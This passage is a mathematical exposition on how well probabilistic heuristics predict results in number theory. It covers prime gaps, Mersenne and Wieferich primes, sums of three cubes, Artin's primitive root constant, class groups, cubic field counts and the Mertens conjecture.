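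Lower bounds come from a covering argument. Choose one remainder for each prime up to z so that every whole number from 1 to y has the chosen remainder for at least one prime. The Chinese remainder theorem then supplies an n for which n + 1, …, n + y are all divisible by a prime up to z, so none of them is prime if n is larger than z. Freiberg (2026), in *A Tyro's Approach to the Tilted Sieve*, explains a method that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol introduced to make these coverings longer, and gives the strongest current bound, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-6 Astra. The largest gap up to x is at least a constant times

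$$\frac{(\log x)(\log_2 x)^2\log_4 x}{(\log_3 x)^2},$$

where log₂ x means log log x, and so on. For numbers with about 434,000 digits, the average gap is a million. Ignoring the constant, this bound guarantees a gap 27 times the average, where Cramér's conjecture allows a million times.

### Maier's theorem

Cramér's model also predicts how many primes an interval contains. For any fixed A > 2, with probability 1, the interval from x to x + (log x)^A contains close to the average number of members of the model's random set whenever x is large enough. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that this is false for the primes. For every A > 1, there are arbitrarily large x for which the interval contains more primes than average by a fixed proportion, and others for which it contains fewer by a fixed proportion.

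The proof arranges whole numbers in a grid. Let Q be the product of all primes up to z. Each row of the grid is the interval from a multiple of Q to y places beyond it, and each column is an arithmetic progression with difference Q.

- If a column's position j shares a factor with Q, the whole column is divisible by that factor and has essentially no primes. The primes spread evenly over the remaining columns.
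- The average number of primes in a row therefore depends on how many j up to y have no prime factor up to z. Treating divisibility by small primes as independent gives a proportion of about e^(−γ)/log z, where γ = 0.5772… is Euler's constant.
- When y is a fixed power of z, this estimate is off by a fixed factor. For y = z², the only survivors are 1 and the primes between z and y, about y/log y numbers. The ratio to the estimate is e^γ/2, or 0.89.

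The ratio moves above and below 1 as the power of z changes. It is 0.93 at y = z^2.1 and reaches 1.01 near y = z^2.76. Since z can be nearly as large as log x, or smaller, some intervals of length (log x)^2.1 have about 7% fewer primes than average and others have about 1% more.

Such intervals are rare. Atle Selberg showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that almost all intervals much longer than (log x)² contain close to the average number of primes. A test on randomly chosen intervals would therefore miss the effect. Maier found it by looking for intervals where the independence assumption would fail worst.

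### Granville's correction and the random sieve

Andrew Granville pointed out in 1995 that the same intervals are good places to look for long gaps. He built a random set by removing every number with a prime factor up to about log x, then including each remaining number with a probability high enough to restore the overall density 1/log x.

Consider an interval of length y, about (log x)², that starts at a multiple of Q. It has about y/log y numbers left after the small primes have removed theirs. Each is prime with probability about (e^γ/2)(log y)/log x, so the expected number of primes is (e^γ/2)y/log x, or 0.89 times Cramér's figure. The chance of no primes at all is e raised to minus this number. There are still almost x such starting points, in the sense that their number is x to a power that tends to 1. An empty interval should therefore occur when the expected number of primes is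 about log x, which gives

$$y = 2e^{-\gamma}(\log x)^2 \approx 1.1229\,(\log x)^2.$$

Banks and colleagues extended the idea with a model that picks a random remainder for every prime up to about x^0.56 and removes all numbers that leave the chosen remainder when divided by that prime. Stopping at √x instead would leave a set about 12% denser than the primes. They proved that the model's set satisfies the Hardy–Littlewood formula with an error of about √x for small enough patterns, so it has the dependences that Cramér's model lacks.

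The largest gap in their set is about the largest y for which W_y log y is at most 1.1229(log x)², where W_y is the fewest numbers that can survive in an interval of length y when we remove one remainder class modulo each prime up to √(y/log y). If W_y is about y/log y, as many specialists believe, the largest gap is about 1.1229(log x)², which matches Granville's constant. But the best proven lower bound for W_y is much smaller, so gaps in the model could exceed (log x)² by a factor of roughly log log x/(2 log log log x).

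Banks and colleagues also showed that the ratio of the model's largest gap to (log x)² would grow without limit if there were *exceptional zeros*, which are hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions very close to 1. Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis rules out such zeros but does not determine W_y, so whether the constant is exactly 1.1229 is open even for the model.

### Record gaps

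A gap between consecutive primes is a *record*, or maximal, gap if it is longer than every gap before it. Caldwell's *Table of Known Maximal Gaps* lists 85 of them. Its figures are one smaller than the differences used here because it counts the composite numbers between the two primes. The three newest records have lengths 1,676, 1,724 and 1,854, which are 0.85, 0.83 and 0.87 times (log p)², where p is the prime at the start of the gap. Robert Smith and Brian Kehrig found the gap of 1,854, which follows the prime 101,412,319,996,363,309,069.

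Apart from the primes 2, 3 and 7, the highest ratio is 0.9206, for the gap of 1,132 after 1,693,182,318,746,371. *New prime gaps between 10¹⁵ and 5 × 10¹⁶* (Nyman and Nicely, 2003) identified this as the first gap of 1,000 or more between consecutive primes.

Kourbatov and Wolf (2019), in *Predicting Maximal Gaps in Sets of Primes*, derive a different formula for the typical largest gap. They start from the observation that the number of gaps of a given even length d falls off roughly exponentially with d. The total number of gaps and their total length fix the two unknowns in this law. The largest gap should then be near the d for which the law gives exactly one gap of that length:

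$$G(x)\approx\frac{x}{\pi(x)}\,\log\frac{2\,\pi(x)^2}{x}.$$

For large x this is about (log x)² − 2 log x log log x.

| x | Largest gap up to x | Kourbatov–Wolf | Cadwell | (log x)² | 1.1229(log x)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 282 | 304 | 367 | 429 | 482 |
| 10¹² | 540 | 579 | 672 | 763 | 857 |
| 10¹⁵ | 906 | 945 | 1,071 | 1,193 | 1,340 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,442 | 1,404 | 1,563 | 1,718 | 1,929 |
| 10²⁰ | 1,724 | 1,762 | 1,944 | 2,121 | 2,381 |

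The Kourbatov–Wolf formula is within one and a half average gaps of the actual value in every row, but its derivation is less convincing than its fit. It takes the largest gap to be the length at which the exponential law predicts one gap of exactly that length. Below 10¹⁸, the same law also predicts about 20 longer gaps, and the formula works only because those gaps are missing.

Divisibility by small primes explains much of the shortage of long gaps. Cramér's model predicts about 6.6 gaps longer than 1,442 below 10¹⁸, but there are none, which has a probability of about 1 in 700 under the model. We can refine the model by excluding multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7 and making every other number 4.375 times as likely to be prime. This keeps the average density the same but makes long runs without primes less likely, because there are fewer candidates and each has a higher chance of being prime.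 The refined model predicts only about 1.4 gaps longer than 1,442, so finding none is unremarkable.

### How much the largest gap should vary

Even when a formula correctly predicts the typical largest gap between primes, the actual largest gap can differ from it by chance. Kourbatov and Wolf measured this variation by grouping the primes by their remainder when divided by a number q, which gives many sequences, each with its own record gaps. For q = 16,001 there are 16,000 sequences. They subtracted the predicted trend from each record gap and divided the result by the average gap in that sequence.

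The results closely follow the *Gumbel distribution*, which describes the largest of many independent values and has a longer tail on the high side. If its scale is one average gap, the chance that the largest gap exceeds the trend by t average gaps is 1 − exp(−e^(−t)), or about 5% for t = 3. The measured scales for primes lie between 0.7 and 1 average gap.

The gap of 1,132 is 4.6 average gaps above the trend. An excess that large has a probability of about 1% at a scale of 1, and less at smaller scales. But we picked this gap because it has the highest ratio in the table. The table runs from 2 to 10²⁰, which is about 45 factors of e, and each factor gives a nearly independent chance of an outlier, so one gap like this is weak evidence against the trend.

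Another test is to count the records. Kourbatov and Wolf estimate the number of record gaps up to x as 2 log li(x). This is twice the number expected from a random sequence with a fixed distribution, because gaps between primes tend to grow. The formula gives 84.5 for x = 10²⁰, and the actual count is 84.

Kourbatov and Wolf also list gaps between primes in residue classes that exceed φ(q)(log p)², the analogue of Cramér's bound. For q up to 30,000 and primes below 10⁹, they list 51 exceptions, some of which appear twice, under q and 2q. The highest ratio of gap to bound is 1.148, for q = 18,692. The exceptions are very few compared with the roughly 270 million residue classes searched, and Kourbatov and Wolf conjecture that they make up a zero proportion of record gaps. A ratio above Granville's constant, 1.1229, in such a short sequence does not refute it, since his argument concerns the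 limit.

### Why the records cannot separate the constants

Shanks's constant of 1 and Granville's of 1.1229 differ by 12%. At x = 10²⁰, the correction term 2 log x log log x is 17% of (log x)², which is more than the difference between the constants. The term falls below 1% of (log x)² only when x has more than 600 digits. Chance adds a spread of one average gap, which is 2% of (log x)² at x = 10²⁰.

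Granville's effect is also absent at sizes that computers can search. Near 10²⁰, (log x)² is about 2,120, and the relevant primes are those up to 43. Among the 2,122 consecutive numbers just after a multiple of the product of these primes, 306 have no prime factor up to 43 and so could be prime. The average interval of that length has 301 such candidates, so these special intervals are slightly less favorable than average for a long gap. The two counts become equal when x is near 10⁴³, and even at 10⁴³⁴ the special intervals have only 3% fewer candidates than average. Other choices of remainders might leave fewer candidates, but nobody knows the minimum for large y.

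Longer gaps are known far beyond 10²⁰, but they don't help test predictions of record gaps, because nobody can search all the smaller primes to find the true record. For example, Mario Vojvoda found a gap of 59,724 after a 611-digit prime. It is 42.5 times the average gap there, but its ratio to (log p)² is only 0.03.

### Mersenne primes

A heuristic can also predict how many rare events to expect. If the events are independent and individually unlikely, their number approximately follows the *Poisson distribution*, so when the expected number is m, the chance of exactly n events is about e^(−m)mⁿ/n!. An observed count n rules out a value of m at the 95% level if, under that m, the probability of n or more events, or of n or fewer, is below 2.5%.

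A *Mersenne prime* is a prime of the form 2^p − 1, where p must be prime. The first few are 3, 7, 31 and 127. The logarithm of 2^p − 1 is about p log 2, so the simplest guess is that it is prime with probability 1/(p log 2). Adding this over all primes p up to 143 million gives an expected count of 4.6, but 52 Mersenne primes are known.

The guess leaves out a strong restriction on the factors. Every prime factor of 2^p − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by p, and for odd p it also leaves remainder 1 on division by 2p. The number therefore cannot have a factor below 2p. By Mertens' formula, this makes it about e^γ log(2p) times as likely to be prime, so the probability becomes

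$$\frac{e^{\gamma}\log(2p)}{p\log 2}.$$

For p = 136,279,841, this is about 1 in 2.7 million. Primes near p have density 1/log p, which nearly cancels the factor log(2p) when we add up the probabilities. The expected number of Mersenne primes with exponent up to y is therefore about

$$\frac{e^{\gamma}}{\log 2}\,\log y \approx 2.57\log y.$$

This is the Lenstra–Pomerance–Wagstaff prediction, which implies 1.78 Mersenne primes on average each time the exponent doubles. The same kind of sum converges for the Fermat numbers 2^(2ⁿ) + 1. Caldwell notes that the simplest guess gives 2/log 2, or about 2.9 primes in total. Five Fermat primes are known.

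The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), a volunteer project, found the 52nd known Mersenne prime on 12 October 2024. Its exponent is 136,279,841 and it has 41,024,320 digits (GIMPS 2024). The predicted number of Mersenne primes up to that exponent is 48.1. By the end of November 2026, GIMPS had found no others and had tested every exponent below 142,998,041 at least once. It had double-checked only those below 84,267,107, so an undetected error could still have caused it to miss a prime above that point.

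| Exponent | Expected | Known |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000,000 | 43.2 | 39 |
| 20,000,000 to 84,267,107 | 3.7 | 12 |
| 84,267,107 to 142,998,041 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Total | 48.3 | 52 |

The count of 12 in the middle row is not a fair test of the prediction, because people noticed this range for being crowded. A Poisson count with mean 3.7 reaches 12 only once in about 2,000 trials, but that would be evidence of failure only if we had chosen the range before seeing the exponents. *51st known Mersenne prime found*, a University of Nebraska–Lincoln newsletter, described these 12 as a "lucky streak" with triple the expected number. The total of 52 is well inside the Poisson range for a mean of 48.3, which is about 35 to 62.

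The total of 52 known Mersenne primes confirms that the restriction on factors matters, because the prediction without it is 4.6, and a count of 52 is consistent with expected totals of about 39 to 68. The count is much weaker evidence about the exact constant. In 1964 Donald Gillies proposed 2/log 2 in place of e^γ/log 2, which gives a prediction of 54.2, also within that range. His constant is larger by a factor of 2e^(−γ), or about 12%, which is also the difference between Granville's and Shanks's predictions. The two predictions for Mersenne primes would differ by two standard deviations only after about 264 had been found, at exponents near 10⁴⁵.

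The treatment of small exponents changes the prediction by a similar amount. Adding the probabilities prime by prime, with log(2p) as above, gives 50.5 instead of 48.3. For p = 2 the formula gives an impossible probability of 1.78, so the prediction is uncertain by at least one or two even without random variation.

### Wieferich primes

Every odd prime p divides 2^(p−1) − 1, by Fermat's little theorem. If p² also divides that number, p is a *Wieferich prime*. Arthur Wieferich showed in 1909 that a certain kind of counterexample to Fermat's last theorem would require such a prime. Only two are known, 1,093 and 3,511.

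A prime p is a Wieferich prime if it divides (2^(p−1) − 1)/p. The heuristic treats this quotient as a random number, so p divides it with probability 1/p. The expected number of Wieferich primes up to x is then the sum of 1/p over the odd primes up to x, which is about log log x − 0.24. Computers have searched up to 2⁶⁴, where the expected number is about 3.6, and found two. A Poisson count with that mean is 2 or less about 31% of the time, so the search result is consistent with the prediction.

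Two events are compatible with any mean from 0.24 to 7.2, so the heuristic would pass this test even if the true rate were double the predicted one or less than a tenth of it. The data also fit the possibility that there are only two Wieferich primes. The heuristic predicts an average of 1.7 between 3,511 and 2⁶⁴, which gives an 18% probability of finding none there. The search would have to reach about 10⁵² for the heuristic to predict an average of one more beyond the present limit, so more computing will not settle the matter.

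### Sums of three cubes

Some whole numbers are sums of three integer cubes, which may be negative. For example, 3 = 1³ + 1³ + 1³ = 4³ + 4³ + (−5)³. A cube leaves remainder 0, 1 or 8 on division by 9, so a number that leaves remainder 4 or 5 cannot be such a sum. In 1992 Heath-Brown conjectured that every other number is a sum of three cubes in infinitely many ways, and predicted how often the solutions occur.

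There are about 8B³ triples of whole numbers between −B and B, and their cubes add up to values spread over a range proportional to B³. The chance that a triple's cubes add up to a given k therefore falls as fast as the number of triples grows. Each doubling of B then adds the same expected number of solutions, so the expected total grows like a constant times log B.

The constant depends on k through local factors, as for prime patterns. There are 343 possible triples of remainders on division by 7, so if the sums of cubes were spread evenly, 49 triples would give each remainder. Only 27 give remainder 3, so the local factor for k = 3 is 27/49, or 0.55. For k = 42, which is a multiple of 7, 54 triples are usable and the factor is 1.10.

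Andrew Booker found the first solution for 33 in 2019, using a search that orders solutions by their smallest member, ignoring signs. Later that year he and Andrew Sutherland found one for 42, the last number below 100 without a known solution:

$$42=(-80538738812075974)^3+80435758145817515^3+12602123297335631^3.$$

They also found a third solution for 3, which answered a question Louis Mordell raised in 1953. The largest number in that solution has 21 digits.

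The table compares Heath-Brown's prediction with the known solutions, up to the smallest of the three numbers in the largest solution. Rearranging the three cubes does not count as a new solution.

| k | Predicted solutions | Smallest member up to | Expected | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.061 log B | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 | 3 |
| 33 | 0.089 log B | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 | 1 |
| 42 | 0.113 log B | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 4.2 | 1 |

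Each count is within the Poisson range for its mean (0 to 6, 0 to 7 and 1 to 9). The counts total 5 solutions, while the formula predicts 9.9. If the formula is right, the probability of a total of 5 or fewer is about 7%.

This is weaker evidence of an error than it looks, because Booker and Sutherland chose 33 and 42 after earlier searches had failed to find solutions for them. There are 777 numbers below 1,000 that could be sums of three cubes. If solutions were as rare for all of them as for 33, we would expect about 33 of the 777 to have no solution up to the size of the one Booker found. After Booker and Sutherland's searches, seven numbers below 1,000 still had no known solution, the smallest being 114.

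For k = 3, the three known solutions are compatible with any mean from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true density could be a quarter of Heath-Brown's value or more than three times that value. A search would have to go about 13 million times further before Heath-Brown's formula predicts one more solution.

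## How to recognise a missing dependence

Before anyone had counted twin primes very far, Hardy and Littlewood knew that the divisibility of x and the divisibility of x + 2 are dependent. In other problems, mathematicians published a constant and learned only later, from a computer calculation or a better argument, that they had missed a dependence.

### Artin's density for primitive roots

A number g is a *primitive root* of a prime p if the powers of g leave every nonzero remainder on division by p. The powers of 10 do this for p = 7, which is why the decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats only after six digits. In 1927 Emil Artin conjectured how often this happens for a fixed g. Moree, in *Artin's primitive root conjecture*, a survey, gives a simple version of the heuristic:

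1. The number g fails for p exactly when some prime q divides p − 1 and g^((p−1)/q) leaves remainder 1 on division by p.
2. A prime q divides p − 1 for one prime p in every q − 1, by de la Vallée Poussin's theorem on arithmetic progressions.
3. When q does divide p − 1, there are q remainders whose qth power is 1, and g^((p−1)/q) is one of them. The chance that it is 1 itself is 1/q, unless g is a perfect qth power.
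4. Each q therefore causes a failure with probability 1/(q(q − 1)). If the different q act independently, the share of primes with g as a primitive root is

$$A=\prod_q\left(1-\frac{1}{q(q-1)}\right)=0.3739558\ldots$$

The running product at q = 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 is 0.5, 0.417, 0.396, 0.386 and 0.383. The density does not depend on g, as long as g is not −1 or a perfect power.

### The Lehmers' counts and the repair for base 5

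In 1957 Emma and Derrick Lehmer tested the conjecture by computer. Their counts agreed with A for some bases but not for others. Artin found the mistake and sent them a correction in 1958. *Refinements of Artin's primitive root conjecture* (2025) quotes his comment, "I was careless but the machine caught up with me."

Base 5 shows what he had missed. For q = 2, the failure in step 1 means that 5 leaves the same remainder as a square on division by p, and by Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity this happens exactly when p ends in 1 or 9. For q = 5, a failure requires 5 to divide p − 1, so p must end in 1. Every prime that fails because of 5 has therefore already failed because of 2. The factor 1 − 1/20 = 19/20 counts those failures a second time. Dividing it out gives

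$$\frac{20}{19}\,A=0.39364\ldots$$

The correction to the total is only 5%, but the error within each last digit is huge.

| Prime ends in | Share with 5 as a primitive root, if independent | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 39.4% | 78.7% |
| 7 | 39.4% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 39.4% | 0 |
| All primes | 37.4% | 39.4% |

We need about 5,400 primes, or all the primes below about 53,000, to separate 37.4% from 39.4% by three standard deviations. If we sort the primes by last digit, those below 100 already suggest a dependence. The number 5 is a primitive root for 11 of the 13 that end in 3 or 7, where independence predicts about 5. It is a primitive root for none of the ten that end in 1 or 9, where independence predicts 3 or 4.

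Other bases work the same way. For example, −3 is a square modulo p exactly when p leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, so the factor 5/6 drops out and the density rises to 0.449. More generally, suppose g is not a perfect power and adding √g to the rationals gives a field with odd discriminant D. *Character sums for primitive root densities* (Lenstra, Moree and Stevenhagen, 2011) then multiplies A by an "entanglement correction factor".

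$$E=1-\prod_{p\mid D}\frac{-1}{p^2-p-1}.$$

For 13 the factor is 1 + 1/155, and detecting its difference from 1 would take about 360,000 primes. For 21 = 3 × 7 it is 1 − 1/205. For 2 the discriminant is even, so Artin's original constant is correct.

Moree notes that the correction Helmut Hasse printed in the 1964 edition of a textbook fails for composite g with remainder 1 when divided by 4. Moree also describes a later mistake of the same kind by François Rodier. Rodier needed the density of primes that have 2 as a primitive root and leave remainder 3, 19 or 27 when divided by 28. These are three of the twelve possible classes, so he expected A/4. But none of the three leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, so 7 can never prevent 2 from being a primitive root, and its factor of 41/42 must be removed from A/4. The correct density is 21A/82, about 2.4% higher.

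Averaging over bases hides the problem. Goldfeld and Stephens proved that the mean density over many g is A, with no correction, so a study that pooled its bases would have confirmed Artin's constant.

### Hooley's theorem and the 2026 proofs

In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved the corrected formula on the assumption of a Riemann hypothesis. The difficulty is that infinitely many q can cause a failure. For base 2 and primes up to x, Hooley split them into ranges:

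- For q up to (log x)/6, inclusion–exclusion over all combinations of q gives the main term.
- From there to about √x/(log x)², the Riemann hypothesis limits the number of failures.
- In a narrow band around √x, it is enough to bound the number of primes p for which q divides p − 1.
- For larger q, the prime p must divide 2^m − 1 for some m below √x/log x, and those numbers have too few prime factors to matter.

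The hypothesis concerns *number fields*, which are the rationals enlarged by roots of polynomials. Each number field has a zeta function, and Hooley needed the hypothesis for the zeta functions of the fields that contain the kth roots of 1 and of g, for every k without repeated prime factors.

Alpöge's proof of November 2026 covers only the fields built from roots of 1, whose zeta functions are products of Dirichlet L-functions. These include the field generated by √5 but not the one generated by the cube roots of 1 and 5. Cook (2026), in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the extended hypothesis, which covers all number fields, as the next step.

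Axiom Math (2026) proved the extended Riemann hypothesis for totally real fields and CM fields in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, but the field with the cube roots of 5 is neither. Cureton and Thorner (2026) proved in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* that, for every number field, no zero has a real part above 1 − 1/6000. They followed a strategy from recent work on Artin's conjecture. In early December Alpöge announced a proof of the extended hypothesis, which would establish what Hooley assumed. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), he had released only the statement, with the proof to follow.

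### Polynomials over finite fields

Number theorists often test a conjecture on polynomials first, because they can prove more about them. One example is the polynomials in u whose coefficients are 0, 1 or 2, with arithmetic modulo 3. Irreducible polynomials correspond to the primes, and about one in d polynomials of degree d is irreducible.

The Bateman–Horn recipe carries over directly to polynomials. Let g run over all polynomials in u of degree n with coefficients in the field of three elements. There are 2 × 3ⁿ choices of g, and each value g³ + u has degree 3n, so treating the values as random polynomials gives a guess of about 2 × 3ⁿ/(3n) irreducible values. The recipe then corrects for divisibility by each irreducible polynomial. Cubing only permutes the remainders modulo an irreducible polynomial, so exactly one remainder of g makes g³ + u divisible by it, as for a random polynomial.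 Every local factor is therefore 1, and the recipe leaves the guess unchanged.

| Degree of g | Number of g | Predicted irreducible values | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 54 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 162 | 13.5 | 0 |

The cycle has period 4, so the ratio does not converge to 1. The cause is the parity of the number of factors. In arithmetic modulo 3, the derivative of g³ is 3g²g′ = 0, so the derivative of g³ + u is always 1, and therefore g³ + u never has a repeated factor. A theorem of Ludwig Stickelberger determines whether the number of irreducible factors is even or odd from the *discriminant*, a number computed from the leading coefficient and the values of the derivative at the roots. Those values are all 1, so the parity depends only on the degree and the leading coefficient of g.

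When n is a multiple of 4, g³ + u always has an even number of factors, so it is never irreducible. When n is even but not a multiple of 4, the number of factors is always odd, which doubles the chance that g³ + u is irreducible. When n is odd, one of the two possible leading coefficients gives an even number of factors and the other gives an odd number. The total number of irreducible values then matches the prediction, but they all come from the half of the inputs that gives an odd number of factors.

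Richard Swan had noticed an extreme case in 1962. With coefficients modulo 2, g⁸ + u³ is reducible for every g, although no single irreducible polynomial divides all the values. Brian Conrad, Keith Conrad and Robert Gross explained such failures in *Prime specialization in genus 0* (2008). They multiply the prediction by 1 − M, where M is the average of the nonzero values of the *Möbius function* over the inputs of a given degree. This function is +1 for an even number of distinct irreducible factors, −1 for an odd number, and 0 if a factor repeats. For g³ + u, 1 − M is 0, 2 or 1, which matches the table.

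The trouble arises only for polynomials in x^p, where p is the characteristic (3 for x³ + u and 2 for x⁸ + u³), which have derivative zero in x. *On the Bateman-Horn conjecture for polynomials over large finite fields* (2014) proves the usual prediction for polynomials outside this class, for inputs of fixed degree as the field of coefficients grows. *Möbius cancellation on polynomial sequences and the quadratic Bateman-Horn conjecture* (2020) settles the degree 2 case over some fixed fields. Over the whole numbers, no nonconstant polynomial has derivative zero, so this obstruction gives no reason to doubt the prediction for n² + 1. But it shows that a heuristic can account for every small prime and still miss a dependence, because divisibility by any single prime doesn't determine the parity of the number of prime factors.

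### Class groups

In some number fields, factorisation into primes is not unique. For example, if we add √−5 to the rationals, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The *class group* of a field is a finite commutative group that measures this failure, and its size is the *class number*.

In the early 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra proposed that class groups behave like random groups, each appearing with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its number of symmetries. The cyclic group of order 9 has 6 symmetries and the product of two groups of order 3 has 48, so the cyclic group should appear eight times as often. For *imaginary quadratic* fields, which come from the square root of a negative number, the rule implies that 3 divides the class number in

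$$1-\prod_{k\ge1}\left(1-3^{-k}\right)=44.0\%$$

of cases. For *real quadratic* fields the product starts at k = 2 and the share is 16.0%. Cohen and Lenstra left out the prime 2, because the primes that divide the discriminant already fix part of the group there.

Cohen and Jacques Martinet extended the predictions to other kinds of field. Gunter Malle then computed large tables of class groups, and in *Cohen–Lenstra heuristics and roots of unity* (2008) he reported that many of them did not fit the predictions. The mismatches occurred for a prime p when the base field, or a field between it and the extension field, contained the pth roots of 1. Malle proposed new frequencies that matched the tables much better.

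An analogy with curves over finite fields suggests why. There, the elements of the class group whose order divides p correspond to the vectors that a certain large matrix modulo p leaves fixed. If the base field contains no pth roots of 1 except 1 itself, the matrix behaves like a random invertible one, and for p = 3 it has no nonzero fixed vector with probability 56.0%. If the base field contains all the cube roots of 1, the matrix must also preserve a pairing between vectors, and the probability rises to 63.9%, so the share of class numbers divisible by 3 falls from 44% to 36%. Both kinds of matrix fix two vectors on average, counting zero, so a test of the average would not detect the difference. In 2015 Derek Garton used random matrices of this type to derive a version of Malle's frequencies for curves.

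Bartel and Lenstra (2018), in *On class groups of random number fields*, disproved the general predictions in two other ways. One counterexample concerns *cyclic quartic fields*, which have degree 4 and a cyclic symmetry group of order 4. Each contains exactly one quadratic field, generated by some √D. Apart from powers of 2, the discriminant of the quartic field is D³ times a square A², so the number of fields with a given D and discriminant up to X is proportional to √X/D^(3/2). Because the sum of 1/D^(3/2) over all D is finite, each D keeps a fixed share of the fields as X grows.

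Each cyclic quartic field contains one quadratic field, and the heuristic implies that 3 should divide the class number of that quadratic field in 16% of cases. The true share is below 10%, because the smallest discriminant that can occur with a class number divisible by 3 is 229, and about 90% of cyclic quartic fields contain a quadratic field with a smaller discriminant. About 37% contain √5, which has discriminant 5.

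The problem here comes more from the order in which the fields are listed than from the class groups. Bartel and Lenstra suggest ordering fields by the product of the distinct primes that divide the discriminant. No single quadratic field is then contained in a positive proportion of the fields listed.

The other counterexample involves infinitely many primes at once. The heuristic treats the parts of the class group that belong to different primes as independent, but for some families of fields, known theorems link all the parts. Restricting the prediction to finitely many primes avoids this problem.

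### Cubic fields and a gap that does close

In 1971 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved that the number of cubic fields (number fields of degree 3) with discriminant between 0 and X is asymptotically X/(12ζ(3)), or about 0.0693X, where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. *On the Davenport-Heilbronn theorems and second order terms* (Bhargava, Shankar and Tsimerman, 2010) restates the theorem. Although the constant was proved, the actual counts of fields matched it very poorly. Karim Belabas later extended the counts to discriminants up to 10¹¹.

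| Discriminant up to | Cubic fields | 0.0693X | Ratio | With Roberts's term | Scaled residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 382 | 693 | 0.551 | 375 | +0.35 |
| 10⁶ | 54,600 | 69,326 | 0.788 | 54,557 | +0.18 |
| 10⁸ | 6,248,290 | 6,932,561 | 0.901 | 6,247,067 | +0.49 |
| 10¹⁰ | 661,448,081 | 693,256,144 | 0.954 | 661,438,319 | +0.38 |
| 10¹¹ | 6,715,824,025 | 6,932,561,438 | 0.969 | 6,715,789,120 | +0.43 |

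Someone who had only the fourth column up to 10⁸, and no theorem, could easily have concluded that the constant was 10% too high. In 2001 David Roberts conjectured that the formula needs a second term:

$$\frac{X}{12\,\zeta(3)}+\frac{4\,\zeta(1/3)}{5\,\Gamma(2/3)^3\,\zeta(5/3)}\,X^{5/6}\approx 0.0693\,X-0.1477\,X^{5/6}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The term has no adjustable parameters, and including it reduces the error at 10¹¹ from 3% to less than half the square root of the count.

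The second term comes from a boundary. Every cubic field corresponds to a set of expressions ax³ + bx²y + cxy² + dy³ with whole-number coefficients, and the main term approximates the number of these by a volume. An expression with a = 0 always factors, so it belongs to no field, but the volume includes the region where a is close to 0. The volume at a given a is proportional to a^(−1/3), and replacing the integral over a with a sum over a = 1, 2, 3, … leaves a negative correction, ζ(1/3). Bhargava and colleagues proved Roberts's conjecture by cutting the volume into such slices. *Secondary terms in counting functions for cubic fields* (2011) proves it independently, using a zeta function for these expressions. *Four Perspectives on Secondary Terms in the Davenport-Heilbronn Theorems* (2012) explains that the extra term comes from a second point where that function becomes infinite.

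The same X^(5/6) term appears when we count elements of order 3 in the class groups of quadratic fields. The data for p = 3 therefore also converge slowly to the Cohen–Lenstra predictions, which makes it harder to tell a true discrepancy from a temporary one.

### Diagnosing a discrepancy

A residual far above square-root size means the prediction is missing something. How the residual changes as the range grows and as we divide up the inputs helps us work out what is missing. These checks only work for effects that affect a substantial share of the cases, so they would not have led to Granville's correction for the largest prime gaps.

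1. **A ratio that settles at the wrong value.** Compare the relative error at x with the error at 10x and 100x. More data will not rescue an estimate whose error stays the same, like the twin prime estimate without its constant. The usual cause is that one condition implies or excludes another, and the limiting ratio can identify the condition. For base 5 the count exceeds Artin's prediction by a factor of 1.0526, the inverse of the factor 19/20 that the prediction should have omitted.

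2. **A pattern by residue class.** Sort the inputs by their remainder on division by small numbers, or by degree in the case of polynomials, and compute a scaled residual for each class. This often takes far less data than the total does, and it catches errors that cancel in the total, as they do for g³ + u when the degree of g is odd. A pattern of this sort does not have to be permanent. The main term for cubic fields is the same for every nonzero remainder of the discriminant, while the second term can differ from one remainder to another. The bias between the last digits of consecutive primes should also fade, though very slowly.

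3. **A gap that shrinks slowly.** Measure how fast. For cubic fields, the relative gap falls by a factor of about 2.15 each time X grows 100-fold, which is 100^(1/6), and this points to a missing term of order X^(5/6). A gap proportional to 1/log x suggests that the prediction is in leading-order form. The constant is probably right in both cases, and the way to test it is to derive the next term without fitting it to the counts and see whether the residual falls to square-root size. Waiting is rarely practical, since the gap for cubic fields drops below 1% only near X = 10¹⁴.

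## How to score the record fairly

The heuristics behind Artin's constant and the class group predictions failed because they left something out. But in some of the best-known failures in number theory, people believed a statement because long tables supported it. Before counting such a failure against probabilistic heuristics, we need to check what a heuristic would have predicted.

### The Mertens conjecture

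The Möbius function μ(n) is 1 if the whole number n is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if the number of primes is odd, and 0 if some prime divides n more than once. Let M(x) be the sum of μ(n) for all n up to x. Thomas Stieltjes conjectured in a letter of 1885 that |M(x)| is less than √x for every x above 1. In 1897 Mertens calculated M(x) by hand up to 10,000 and made the same conjecture. Von Sterneck extended the tables and proposed a tighter bound of ½√x for x above 200. According to *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function* (2026), Neubauer showed in 1963 that this tighter bound fails near x = 7.76 billion.

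Nobody has found an x at which |M(x)| exceeds √x, the limit Mertens conjectured. Hurst's *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture* (2016) calculated M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶, and the limit holds throughout. But Odlyzko and te Riele's *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* (1985) proved that M(x)/√x exceeds 1.06 for arbitrarily large x. Hurst raised this figure to 1.826 and showed that the ratio also falls below −1.837.

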